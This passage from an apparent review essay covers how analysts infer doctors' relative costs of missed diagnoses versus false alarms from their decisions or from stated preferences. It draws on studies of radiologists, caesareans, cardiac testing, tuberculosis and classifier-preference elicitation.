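The radiologists' cost ratios averaged 6.71 and ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to decision thresholds of about 15% and 11%. Their accuracy averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 between the same percentiles. They broadly agreed that a missed pneumonia is several times as bad as a false alarm, but differed considerably in their ability to detect pneumonia.

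The average has a standard error of 1.69, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4 to 10, much wider than the estimated spread between radiologists. The average also changes with the choice of patients and the definition of a miss.

| Version of the analysis | Average cost ratio | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.7 | 13% |
| Only patients who used veterans' hospitals more than others | 6.8 | 13% |
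| No adjustment for patients' characteristics | 7.9 | 11% |
| Misses counted only among patients likely to need admission | 9.7 | 9% |
| Only the 44 locations with balanced ages | 13.0 | 7% |

The last row is awkward because those locations have the best evidence of random assignment. But they also have less than a third of the X-rays, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a typical ratio of 4 or 40. The study is therefore better evidence about why radiologists differ than about the exact ratio they share.

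Chan and colleagues simulated giving all radiologists the average accuracy while leaving their cost ratios unchanged, and the standard deviation of pneumonia diagnosis rates fell by 39%. When they gave everyone the average cost ratio and left accuracy unchanged, it fell by 29%. The difference is small compared with the standard errors of 6 and 8 percentage points, and equalizing cost ratios had the larger effect when the researchers counted misses only among patients likely to need admission. Differences in cost ratios therefore contribute about as much as differences in accuracy to the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia.

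Differences in accuracy explain much more of the variation in radiologists' miss rates than differences in cost ratios do. Equalising accuracy cut that variation by 78%, while equalising cost ratios cut it by only 3%. This result held in every version of the analysis.

More accurate radiologists tended to be older and to specialise more in chest X-rays. They wrote shorter reports but took longer over them, so the model's estimate of accuracy may partly reflect effort. They also had slightly lower cost ratios, but this doesn't necessarily mean they cared less about missing pneumonia. Chan and colleagues show that if severe pneumonia is worse to miss than mild pneumonia, a less accurate radiologist will seem to have a higher cost ratio than a more accurate one with the same values. This happens because the less accurate radiologist's borderline patients who do have pneumonia are more likely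 to have a severe case.

The model also assumes that radiologists know their own accuracy. If some misjudge it, their errors may explain some of the remaining differences in cost ratios.

### One diagnosis rate for everyone

Health systems often respond to variation between doctors with guidelines meant to make them act alike. Chan and colleagues simulated such a policy, in which every radiologist uses the same cut-off on the signal. This policy, which they call a fixed threshold, equalises the share of patients each radiologist diagnoses, but the probability at which they act still differs.

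With a cut-off of 1.25, for example, every radiologist would diagnose 10.6% of patients. The radiologist with an accuracy of 0.76 would have to raise their decision threshold from a 13% risk to 14.6%, and the one with an accuracy of 0.93 would have to lower theirs to 9.9%. Both started with a cost ratio of 6.71, but giving them the same diagnosis rate would change their implied ratios to 5.9 and 9.1.

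The table compares this policy with others, weighting errors by a cost ratio of 6.71. A score of 0 represents current practice, and a score of 1 represents no errors.

| Policy | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis rate for everyone | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| Same cost ratio for everyone, with cut-offs suited to each radiologist's accuracy | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Raise the least accurate quarter to the 25th percentile of accuracy | 0.059 | 0.016 |
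| Raise the less accurate half to the median | 0.144 | 0.027 |
| Combine the signals of two radiologists | 0.348 | 0.024 |

For every 100 patients with pneumonia, a uniform diagnosis rate would prevent 3.6 false positives but add 0.6 false negatives. If one false negative is as bad as 6.71 false positives, the added false negatives are as bad as 4.0 false positives, so the policy would do slightly more harm than good. The standard error is much larger than the estimated net harm, so the simulation is better evidence that a uniform rate would not help than that it would do harm.

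Giving all radiologists the same cost ratio would help very little, because most already have a ratio close to the average. Improving their accuracy would help far more. The figure for pairs of radiologists is an upper bound, because it is calculated as if their errors were independent, but two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

These comparisons depend on which cost ratio society should use. If that ratio were very different from the radiologists' own, changing their thresholds could do more good than training them. In the extreme case where missing a pneumonia did no harm, the best policy would be to diagnose nobody, and accuracy would not matter.

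### Caesarean sections

In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2014) studied about a million births in New Jersey between 1997 and 2006 and attributed differences between doctors to skill rather than preferences. Chan and colleagues contrast this work with the CT scan study for that reason.

Currie and MacLeod predicted each mother's chance of a caesarean from medical risk factors such as a breech baby or a previous caesarean. They then estimated a slope and an intercept for each doctor. The slope measures how strongly the doctor's decisions respond to that risk, and the intercept measures how often the doctor operates in general. They interpret the slope as diagnostic skill. The average slope was about 1, and doctors' slopes ranged from 0.58 at the 1st percentile to 1.49 at the 99th.

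Suppose half of the mothers have a 12% chance of a caesarean with a typical doctor and half have an 88% chance. A doctor with a slope of 0.58 would operate on 24% of the low-risk mothers and 76% of the high-risk ones. A doctor with a slope of 1.49 would operate on 5% and 95%. Both would have an overall rate of 50%, so comparing only their overall rates would not reveal the difference.

Currie and MacLeod estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in diagnostic skill would reduce caesareans by 15.5% among mothers in the lower half of the risk range and raise them by 5.5% among those in the upper half. Bad outcomes would fall by 15.3% in the lower half and 9.1% in the upper half. A hospital that told all its doctors to operate less would miss this gain and could harm the mothers who most need surgery.

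This method cannot recover a cost ratio because the intercept combines the doctor's surgical skill, general beliefs about patients and financial incentives, and the data do not separate them. For example, a good surgeon should operate more often because their operations are safer.

The slope also reflects things other than accuracy. Doctors who notice something important that the birth record omits, or who respect patients' wishes, will sometimes depart from what the record predicts. This flattens their slopes and makes them appear less skilled. Currie and MacLeod acknowledge this but argue from other research that patients' wishes explain little of the variation in treatment. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by judging accuracy from later diagnoses of pneumonia instead of from agreement with a prediction.

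### Why averaging makes experts look inaccurate

Researchers often summarize a group of experts by averaging their true positive rates and their false positive rates. If the experts use different thresholds, the two averages together understate their accuracy, even when all of them are equally accurate.

The ROC curve bends downwards, so a straight line between any two points on it runs below the curve. The average of two operating points is the midpoint of that line. This is the performance of someone who tosses a coin before each case to decide which of two thresholds to use, which is worse than using one good threshold for every case.

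Suppose two radiologists both have an accuracy of 2 on the scale from the trauma example. Dr Clark is strict, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 2%. Dr Davis is lenient, with rates of 98% and 50%. Their rates average 74% and 26%, but either could reach a true positive rate of 91% at a false positive rate of 26% by changing thresholds.

A computer program with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 26% easily beats the average radiologist, but it is less accurate than both Clark and Davis if its accuracy is the same at every threshold. It would then find 37% of ill patients at Clark's false positive rate, where Clark finds 50%, and 95% at Davis's, where Davis finds 98%.

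Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI models reported simple averages of this kind or measures derived from them. They recommend modelling the two rates jointly, because the rates are correlated across readers.

Averaging also distorts the recovered cost ratio. If 10% of patients are ill, Clark's ratio is 1.2 and Davis's is 67. An analyst who treated their average point as a single radiologist would recover a ratio of 9 and an accuracy of 1.3. Both radiologists are much more accurate than that, so the analyst would mistake a strong disagreement about values for poor diagnosis.

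Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, make the same objection to comparing an algorithm with an average doctor, and compare it with each doctor separately. Their data come from free health checks in China for couples planning a pregnancy, at which doctors judged the risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Some doctors called almost every patient high-risk and others almost none, so differences as wide as the one between Clark and Davis occur in practice.

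Their method replaces a doctor with the algorithm only if the doctor's operating point is below the algorithm's ROC curve by more than chance would explain. The algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors by this test. When it replaced those doctors in a separate set of cases, the overall true positive rate rose by 46.6% and the false positive rate fell by 10.1%. The test assumes that each doctor applies the same cost ratio to every patient. A doctor who was deliberately more cautious with some couples than with others could fall below the curve without being any worse at judging risk.

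## What besides values can shift a practitioner's threshold?

A doctor who starts treating patients at a true risk of 5% appears to think that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But if she believes those patients have a 20% risk, her own cost ratio is 4, and the difference comes from her overestimating the odds almost fivefold. She might also reach a 5% threshold because she relies too heavily on one symptom, misjudges how good she is at diagnosis, or earns a fee for each treatment. Researchers have tested for several of these causes, but every test has to assume something about the doctor.

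### Misjudged probabilities

Practitioners often overestimate risk by a wide margin. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them doctors. Participants read about four patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research. For three of the patients, participants also said whether they would treat.

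| Patient and test result | Probability from research | Median estimate | Would treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected pneumonia, positive chest X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Suspected pneumonia, negative chest X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Chest pain, positive exercise stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 78.1% |
| Foul-smelling urine, positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 71.1% |
| Foul-smelling urine, negative culture | 0–0.11% | 5% | 7.8% |

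The man with foul-smelling urine had no pain or difficulty urinating, so bacteria in his sample would probably not mean an infection that needed treatment. Given the risk estimated from research, anyone who would prescribe him antibiotics after a positive culture is acting as if a missed infection were at least 11 times as bad as a needless prescription. But if a practitioner believes his risk is 80%, treating him implies only that they consider a missed infection at least a quarter as bad as a needless prescription.

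An analyst can't correct for this by dividing every recovered ratio by the same number, because the size of the error varies. For the woman with chest pain, the median estimate overstated the odds of heart disease by a factor of 2 to 11 before the stress test and by a factor of 19 to 114 after a positive result. Practitioners reacted as if the positive result multiplied the odds by 21, but the factor based on research is between 2.0 and 2.7. After a negative chest X-ray, they lowered the odds of pneumonia by about the right factor, and their estimates were wrong mainly because their initial estimate of 80% was too high.

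*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, also found overestimates in all six of its scenarios. It is less clear whether doctors act on the numbers they give in surveys. One of Morgan and colleagues' participants said estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". The researchers also suggest that estimates for infections may be high because doctors often give antibiotics, appropriately, when an infection is only moderately likely. If so, the habit of treating raises the estimate.

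One test is to correct doctors' estimates and see whether they treat fewer patients. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, did this with data from a trial at a student health service in Pennsylvania, where clinicians had learned to judge more accurately whether a sore throat was due to streptococcal bacteria. Their overestimates fell markedly, yet they prescribed antibiotics to 90 of 225 patients (40%) after the training, up from 100 of 290 (34.5%) before. Differences between individual doctors did not shrink either. At a second site in Nebraska, where clinicians heard only a standard lecture, neither estimates nor prescriptions changed much.

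If we treat the patients as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in prescribing runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so a small fall is possible but a large one is unlikely. The analysis was retrospective and covered one clinic, so it can't show that better estimates never matter.

The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to correct recovered ratios with stated beliefs. Suppose a doctor treated patients whose risk she put at 40%, and after the course she puts the same patients at 10% but still treats them. Given her estimates, the lowest ratio that could justify treatment has risen from 1.5 to 9. A course on probability probably didn't make her six times as worried about missing an infection. More likely, she followed a rule about which throats to treat that depended little on her probability estimates.

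Giving clinicians a figure for a particular patient may have more effect than general training. In Cai and colleagues' influenza study, clinicians changed about half of their decisions when given such a figure, though the patients were imaginary and the clinicians made their decisions right after receiving it.

### Evidence given the wrong weight

Doctors may also rank patients wrongly, overestimating the risk of some and underestimating that of others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for this in 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked US hospital. Doctors tested 2.9% of the patients for a blocked coronary artery, using a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. The researchers counted a test as positive if it led to treatment with a stent or open-heart surgery, and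 about 15% of the tests did.

They trained a machine learning model to predict positive results from information available when the patient arrived, and checked it on patients who were not in the training data. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

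Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, whose tests cost about $46,000 per year of life gained. The doctors may have had good reasons that were missing from the data. When the researchers added electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the doctors had seen but the original model lacked, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients. The researchers therefore checked what happened to untested patients instead of relying on the model, and found that 15.6% of those in the highest-risk band had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2%.

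No single cost ratio fits both findings. If doctors judged risk correctly, testing a group with a 1% chance of a positive result would imply a ratio of at least 99. Leaving the 15.6% group untested would imply a ratio of at most 5.4, counting each bad outcome as a blockage that a test would have found. Even the quarter of shifts that tested least tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients while leaving 94% of the highest-risk ones untested, so the conflict probably doesn't arise only because doctors who test readily saw the first group and stricter ones saw the second.

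Doctors may instead have recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail for an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order on even a slight suspicion of heart trouble. Of these patients, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days, still more than twice the guideline figure.

Differences between shifts provided a further check, because patients don't choose which staff are on duty. Patients as a whole did no better on shifts that tested more, but for those at high predicted risk, arriving on one of the highest-testing shifts lowered mortality over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Better care in other ways on those shifts is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped lower-risk patients too.

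The doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms, especially those typical of a heart attack, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients. A simple model with 49 variables predicted the doctors' decisions best, while predicting the test results took 224 variables.

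An analyst can look for this kind of error by checking whether a symptom predicts the decision to test but does not improve predictions of the test result. A doctor who overreacts to chest pain will appear to have a higher cost ratio for patients who report it than for those who report nausea. The analyst has to assume that the doctor's costs are the same for both groups, but a doctor might reasonably fear that missing a heart attack in someone who complained of chest pain would be harder to defend in court.

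### Misjudging one's own accuracy

In Chan and colleagues' model, less accurate radiologists often act on weaker signs of pneumonia to be safe. This precaution works only if they know how accurate they are.

Suppose two radiologists both have a cost ratio of 6.71, the average in that study, and so mean to diagnose pneumonia when its probability exceeds 13%. One has an accuracy of 0.76 but believes it is 0.93, and the other has an accuracy of 0.93 but believes it is 0.76. Putting their mistaken beliefs into the model's cut-off formula gives the following results.

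| Actual accuracy | Believed accuracy | Cut-off used | True risk at the cut-off | Recovered cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 13% | 6.7 |
| 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 16% | 5.1 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 13% | 6.7 |
| 0.93 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 7% | 12.5 |

The overconfident radiologist trusts a reassuring X-ray too much and seems to care less about missed pneumonia, while the underconfident one seems to care almost twice as much as before. These errors are large. The estimated cost ratios in the study varied less, from 5.6 to 7.9 for the middle 80% of radiologists, and smaller errors could produce that much spread among radiologists with identical values.

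Analysts disagree about how much doctors know about their own accuracy. Unlike Chan and colleagues, Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that doctors believe their own predictions are correct. A hospital could test whether radiologists misjudge their accuracy by showing them their own error rates. Those who had misjudged it should then change their thresholds, while those who only weigh the errors differently should keep theirs.

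### Payment, liability and full beds

A doctor's decisions also affect the doctor, the hospital and other patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer represent this with a private benefit from each test, such as a fee. In the simpler notation used here, a doctor who gains F whenever she acts will do so when

p × C_FN + F > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which gives a threshold of (C_FP − F) / (C_FP + C_FN). A shortage of beds has the opposite effect, because each admission then has an extra cost. The table shows what happens to a doctor who thinks a miss harms a patient 9 times as much as a false alarm.

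| What the doctor takes into account | Threshold | Recovered cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only harm to the patient | 10% | 9 |
| Also a fee for acting, worth half a false positive | 5% | 19 |
| Also a personal cost of each miss, such as a lawsuit, worth 10 false positives | 5% | 19 |
| Also harm to others from using a bed, worth one false positive | 20% | 4 |

The fee and the fear of lawsuits lead to the same decisions, so records from one hospital under one set of rules can't separate them. Changing the fee would separate them, because it would move the threshold of the second doctor in the table but not the third. Neither of the large US testing studies observed the same doctors under two payment schemes. Their evidence on incentives is less direct. For example, the CT scan study found that thresholds were unrelated to limits on malpractice claims.

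Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that if doctors judged risk correctly, being paid per test could lead only to over-testing. It would lower the threshold for testing, but doctors would still test the patients at highest risk. Payment alone therefore can't explain why high-risk patients went untested at the hospital they studied, though it may contribute to the excess tests there.

The evidence about capacity is more direct. Testing usually requires an overnight stay, and hospitals have fewer staff at weekends. In a national sample of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, doctors tested fewer of the patients who arrived the day before a weekend. An analyst who assumed that only values mattered would recover a lower cost ratio for those days. But in the single hospital, a patient's chance of a test did not depend on how many tests the hospital had done in the previous 12 to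 28 hours, so the testing facilities do not seem to have been a bottleneck there.

Testing fell on weekends at every level of patient risk, so the weekend effect was not simply a shift in the threshold. Doctors who rank patients correctly would respond to a shortage by dropping the lowest-risk patients they usually test. A hospital that used fees or quotas to discourage testing might therefore lose valuable tests along with wasteful ones.

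A doctor's threshold may also depend on other staff. On a Monday evening, a patient in the highest-risk group had a 16.8% chance of being tested in the tenth of shifts with the lowest testing rates and a 19.9% chance in the tenth with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suspect that triage nurses affect these rates, for example by telling the doctor that a patient with chest pain is sweating. If so, a cost ratio estimated from the doctor's decisions would partly reflect what the nurses chose to pass on.

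### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no number of observations is enough to rule out the wrong explanations of a person's behaviour. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even someone who knew exactly what a doctor would do with every possible patient could not deduce from this what the doctor wanted.

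The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Suppose a doctor treats every patient with a risk above 10% and no one else. She may have a cost ratio of 9 and reason perfectly. She may want nothing and treat patients out of habit. Or she may want to do as much harm as possible, but reason so badly that she always picks the action that does the least. She would make the same decision about every patient in all three cases.

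The last two explanations are absurd, but their complexity gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, habit is close to the simplest explanation, because the program needs little beyond the behaviour itself. The malicious doctor takes barely more code than the benevolent one, since the program only has to reverse one sign in the planner and another in the reward function. A realistic account would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, so it would probably be longer than the account based on habit.

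That last step is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments, and program length depends partly on the programming language. The proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour doesn't rely on the conjecture or on program length. To choose between explanations, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how people reason that can't come from watching them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them.

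Work on cost ratios already relies on some of these assumptions. Elkan's condition that an error must cost more than the corresponding correct decision excludes the malicious doctor, and few people would object to it. But we can't use it to determine whether the doctor who treats at a true risk of 5% has a ratio of 4 or 19, since neither figure is absurd.

### Data and assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which it would help to know how a person reached a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. The call fits both explanations, but Alice would work out the odds from the cards in the first case and study Bob in the second.

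For a doctor, the closest equivalent is a probability written down before the decision. If the doctor who treats at a true risk of 5% had written 20%, a ratio of 4 would be more plausible than a ratio of 19. But the analyst would have to assume she acted on the written number, and the sore throat study gives some reason to doubt that. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn that looking inside Alice's reasoning helps only if we know what its parts stand for.

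Another approach is to assume that a doctor's costs stay the same across situations where her beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a doctor treats untested patients above a true risk of 25%, but those with a positive test above a true risk of 4%. The recovered cost ratios are 3 and 24. If a missed case is equally bad in both groups and she judges untested patients correctly, she must be overestimating the odds eightfold after a positive test. If we don't assume equal costs, she could instead think that a miss is eight times as bad after a positive test. Rambachan's test for mistakes by bail judges needed a similar assumption.

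An analyst can also build particular mistakes into the model. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a general method for decisions made over time, with an example called inverse bounded rational control. Most earlier methods assume a near-ideal decision-maker and estimate only what that person wants. In this example, the decision-maker may also misunderstand how the world works and update beliefs incorrectly after new evidence. The model represents limited reasoning by subtracting penalties from expected utility, roughly for departing from default choices, assumptions about the world and ways of updating beliefs. The analyst can estimate the sizes of these penalties.

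Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this method. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish between factors the analyst imposes and those the analyst learns from behaviour. In the positive-test example, an analyst who imposed a cost ratio of 3 would conclude that the doctor overreacts to test results, while one who imposed correct updating would conclude that her cost ratio rises to 24. The method's advantage is that each analyst has to state the assumption, so others can see how the answer changes without it.

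The analyst also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, argue that a decision can be rational under one theory and irrational under another. They cite an estimate that the benefit of treating suspected tuberculosis is about 36 times the harm, which gives an expected-utility threshold of 2.7%. By that standard, the health workers in South Africa and Lesotho who treated clinic patients above a risk of 27.7% set their threshold far too high. But other theories of rational choice allow for regret, or recommend the option most likely to give an acceptable result even if things go badly. The higher threshold might be reasonable under one of these theories, and an analyst who accepted that theory would not need to explain the threshold as an error.

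## Do experts state the cost ratio they act on, and whose should count?

People find it hard to say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and their answer depends heavily on how the researcher asks. If practitioners could easily state this cost ratio, nobody would need to infer it from their decisions. A stated ratio does, however, avoid some of the influences that distort decisions, such as fees and bed shortages.

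### Four ratios from the same physicians

Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who seem to have tuberculosis of the lungs but whose sputum tests find no bacteria. These tests miss many cases, so physicians often have to decide about treatment without proof. The researchers worked out the cost ratio in four ways.

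The simplest method was to have physicians score each error on a ten-point scale. The median score was 9 for leaving an ill patient untreated and 3 for treating a healthy one, and the median ratio of the first score to the second was 3.

The second method calculated the ratio from the physicians' estimates of the consequences of each error. They typically estimated that 65 of every 100 untreated patients would die and 20 would suffer serious illness, with each illness taking away a quarter of the person's health. If a death counts as 1, the harm of a false negative is 65 + 20 × 0.25, or 70 per 100 patients. For needless treatment, the typical estimates were 0.7 deaths and 1.5 serious illnesses per 100 patients, with each illness taking away 60% of the person's health, so the harm is 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.6, or 1.6 per 100 patients. The median of the physicians' individual ratios was 33.

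For the third ratio, the researchers replaced the physicians' estimates of death and illness with published rates. For the fourth, they returned to the physicians' estimates and added regret. Physicians typically rated a death from withheld treatment as 4 times as regrettable as a natural death, and a death from needless treatment as 3 times as regrettable. Because these two figures are similar, including regret changed the ratio much less than the choice of method did.

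| Source of the ratio | Harm of a false negative | Harm of a false positive | Median cost ratio | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a ten-point scale | 9 | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Published rates of death and illness | 59 | 3.5 | 16 | 5.9% |
| Physicians' own estimates | 71 | 1.7 | 33 | 2.9% |
| Physicians' own estimates, with regret | 252 | 5 | 48 | 2.0% |

The physicians overestimated the death rate from treatment, which is 0.09% in published data, by about eightfold. That error makes needless treatment look worse, so it should have lowered their ratio. Their ratio is still twice the one calculated from published rates, because they estimated the rate of serious illness from side effects at 1.5%, and the published rate is 5.8%.

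The ratio of 16, too, depends partly on the physicians, because it uses their ratings of how bad each illness is. Sreeramareddy and colleagues suspect that some physicians misunderstood the question about side effects and so rated them too severely. If an illness caused by treatment took away 25% of a person's health instead of 60%, the published rates would give a ratio of about 39.

The ten-point scale may have lowered the ratio that physicians stated directly. A physician who scores needless treatment at 1 and believes the ratio is 33 has to score a missed case at 33. The researchers allowed answers above 10 but acknowledge that the scale discourages such answers.

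The median stated ratio was 8 in India, 2 in Pakistan and 1.4 in Bangladesh, which give thresholds of 11%, 33% and 42%. Physicians in all three countries scored missed cases similarly. They differed mainly over needless treatment, which Indian physicians scored at 1 and the others at about 5. Yet Indian physicians rated illness from side effects as more severe than the others did, at a loss of 80% of a person's health compared with 50%. They may have scored needless treatment so low because they thought such side effects were rare. If so, even a directly stated ratio partly reflects beliefs about risk. The samples also differed in age and experience, and each country had its own interviewers, so the figures may not represent national attitudes.

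The researchers did not infer any of the four ratios from real treatment decisions, so we can't tell from the study whether these physicians start treating at a risk of 25%, 2% or some other figure, or which way of asking gives the ratio closest to the one they act on. The tuberculosis vignettes from South Africa and Lesotho allow a more direct comparison between stated ratios and decisions. The health workers' stated weights implied a ratio of about 1.7, which is between the ratio recovered from their decisions using the experts' probabilities and the one recovered using their own. Whether they understated or overstated the ratio they acted on therefore depends on which probabilities are used.

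### Choosing between classifiers

People may find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on either. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) uses such comparisons in a method called metric elicitation. A practitioner sees how many correct decisions and errors of each kind two classifiers make, and picks the one she prefers.

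Suppose one classifier misses 10 cancers per 1,000 patients and raises 200 false alarms, while another misses 20 and raises 100. A doctor who prefers the first accepts 100 more false alarms to avoid 10 misses, so her cost ratio is at least 10. If she prefers the second, it is at most 10.

The algorithm chooses pairs that narrow the range quickly. She first compares neighbouring classifiers with thresholds of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If her cost ratio is fixed, classifiers get better for her as the threshold approaches her ideal and worse beyond it, so if she prefers 25% to 50%, her ideal must be below 50%. The algorithm then divides the remaining half in the same way. Every four comparisons halve the range, so 20 comparisons reduce it to about 3 percentage points. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate.

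They also allow for practitioners who can't tell two similar classifiers apart. Near the ideal threshold, a small shift changes the overall cost very little, so classifiers with thresholds there are the hardest to compare. The possible error in the result grows with the square root of the smallest difference the practitioner can detect. To halve the error, she would have to notice differences a quarter as large.

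Their experiments used simulated practitioners with known cost ratios, which the algorithm recovered almost exactly. So the method works for someone with a fixed ratio, but real practitioners may not have one.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test on people. Ten volunteers compared pairs of classifiers for diagnosing cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of results per 100 patients. The elicited cost ratios were about 2 for two volunteers, between 6 and 7 for six, and 31 for the other two. The figure of 31 is the least precise, because the algorithm stopped when it had narrowed the threshold to between 1.6% and 4.7%, which allows any ratio from 20 to 63.

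Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons between randomly chosen classifiers. Each volunteer's elicited ratio predicted 73% to 100% of their choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten volunteers. However, some comparisons may have been so easy that many other ratios would have predicted the same choices, and Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare with theirs.

All ten volunteers said that missing cancers was worse than raising false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found it easier to compare classifiers. They also said that a description of what each error would mean for patients would have helped, so their answers may differ partly because they imagined different consequences. Half had no knowledge of healthcare and none reported more than some, so the test shows little about how doctors would respond.

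### Judging well-chosen cases

*Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) also uses decisions about individual patients, but its algorithm chooses the patients. The algorithm picks each new case near its current estimate, so it needs far fewer decisions than the hundreds that Laidlaw and Russell's formula requires.

When experts make mistakes, the algorithm keeps the whole range of possible thresholds and updates how likely each part is after each answer, rather than ruling out half of what remains. Suppose all thresholds are equally likely at first, 75% of a doctor's answers are assumed to be right, and she is shown a patient with a 50% risk. If she treats, her threshold now has a 75% chance of being below 50%. The next patient should have a risk of 33%, because her threshold is equally likely to be above or below that figure. If she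 doesn't treat this patient, the next one should have a risk of 44%. A single mistaken answer slows the search, but later answers can correct it.

Doctors waver most over patients near their threshold, so the full method uses the majority answer across several patients with similar risks. It can do the same with a group of doctors to estimate the group's median threshold.

Robertson and colleagues tried this on breast cancer data with simulated experts who used only some of the 30 available measurements. When the experts used 15 of them, the average error in the estimated threshold after 30 cases was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.4 points when the cases came in no particular order. If the true threshold is 10%, the cost ratio is 9, but an estimate 4.6 points too low would give a ratio of 17.5 and one 4.6 points too high would give 5.8.

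*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes a related procedure for classifiers that can return several possible answers when they are unsure, but the procedure has not yet been tested with human users.

The two approaches also differ in whether the doctor has to estimate risk. Doctors comparing classifiers don't, because they see the number of errors. When doctors judge patients instead, misjudged risks still distort the recovered ratio, however well the algorithm chooses the patients.

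### The case for watching and the case for asking

Robertson and colleagues prefer to infer error costs from decisions because of psychology's description-experience gap, which they take to mean that people find it harder to reason about preferences in the abstract than to decide about particular examples. A radiologist, for example, has read thousands of X-rays but has probably never had to choose between two tables of error counts.

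Two small studies suggest that experience can change what professionals say they want. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed staff at hospitals in Glasgow before and after the introduction of a program that flags chest X-rays with possible signs of lung cancer. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers said they preferred false positives to misses and expected to accept an oversensitive program. After using it for at least five months, they said it raised too many false alarms, and few found this acceptable.

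In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people tried a tool that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Four wanted a higher threshold, one wanted a lower one, and three were satisfied. Some of those who wanted it higher said they would rather add a few missed awakenings by hand than delete many false ones.

Neither study shows that anyone's values changed. The staff in Glasgow may have underestimated the number of false alarms. If so, their answers to a question with realistic numbers could have predicted their reaction. They had also said only which error was worse, not by how much. In interviews for *Unmet needs in cellulitis diagnosis*, about a test for a skin infection, 14 of 25 health professionals put finding every case first, while 9 put avoiding false alarms first. Such answers are consistent with a very wide range of cost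 ratios.

The main argument for asking people for a cost ratio is that they can reflect on their answers. The question can give them accurate risks and leave out payment and staffing. If they see that their answer would lead to decisions they dislike, they can revise it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes AI as an opportunity to make the values behind medical decisions explicit, instead of leaving them unspoken or entirely up to professionals.

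Reflection helps less if small changes in wording change the answer. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, warn that questions about values are sensitive to framing and often miss details that matter in real care. A stated ratio is therefore more convincing when different forms of the question give similar answers. In the tuberculosis interviews, the same physicians gave ratios of 3 and 33 when the question was put differently.

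### What patients and professionals will trade

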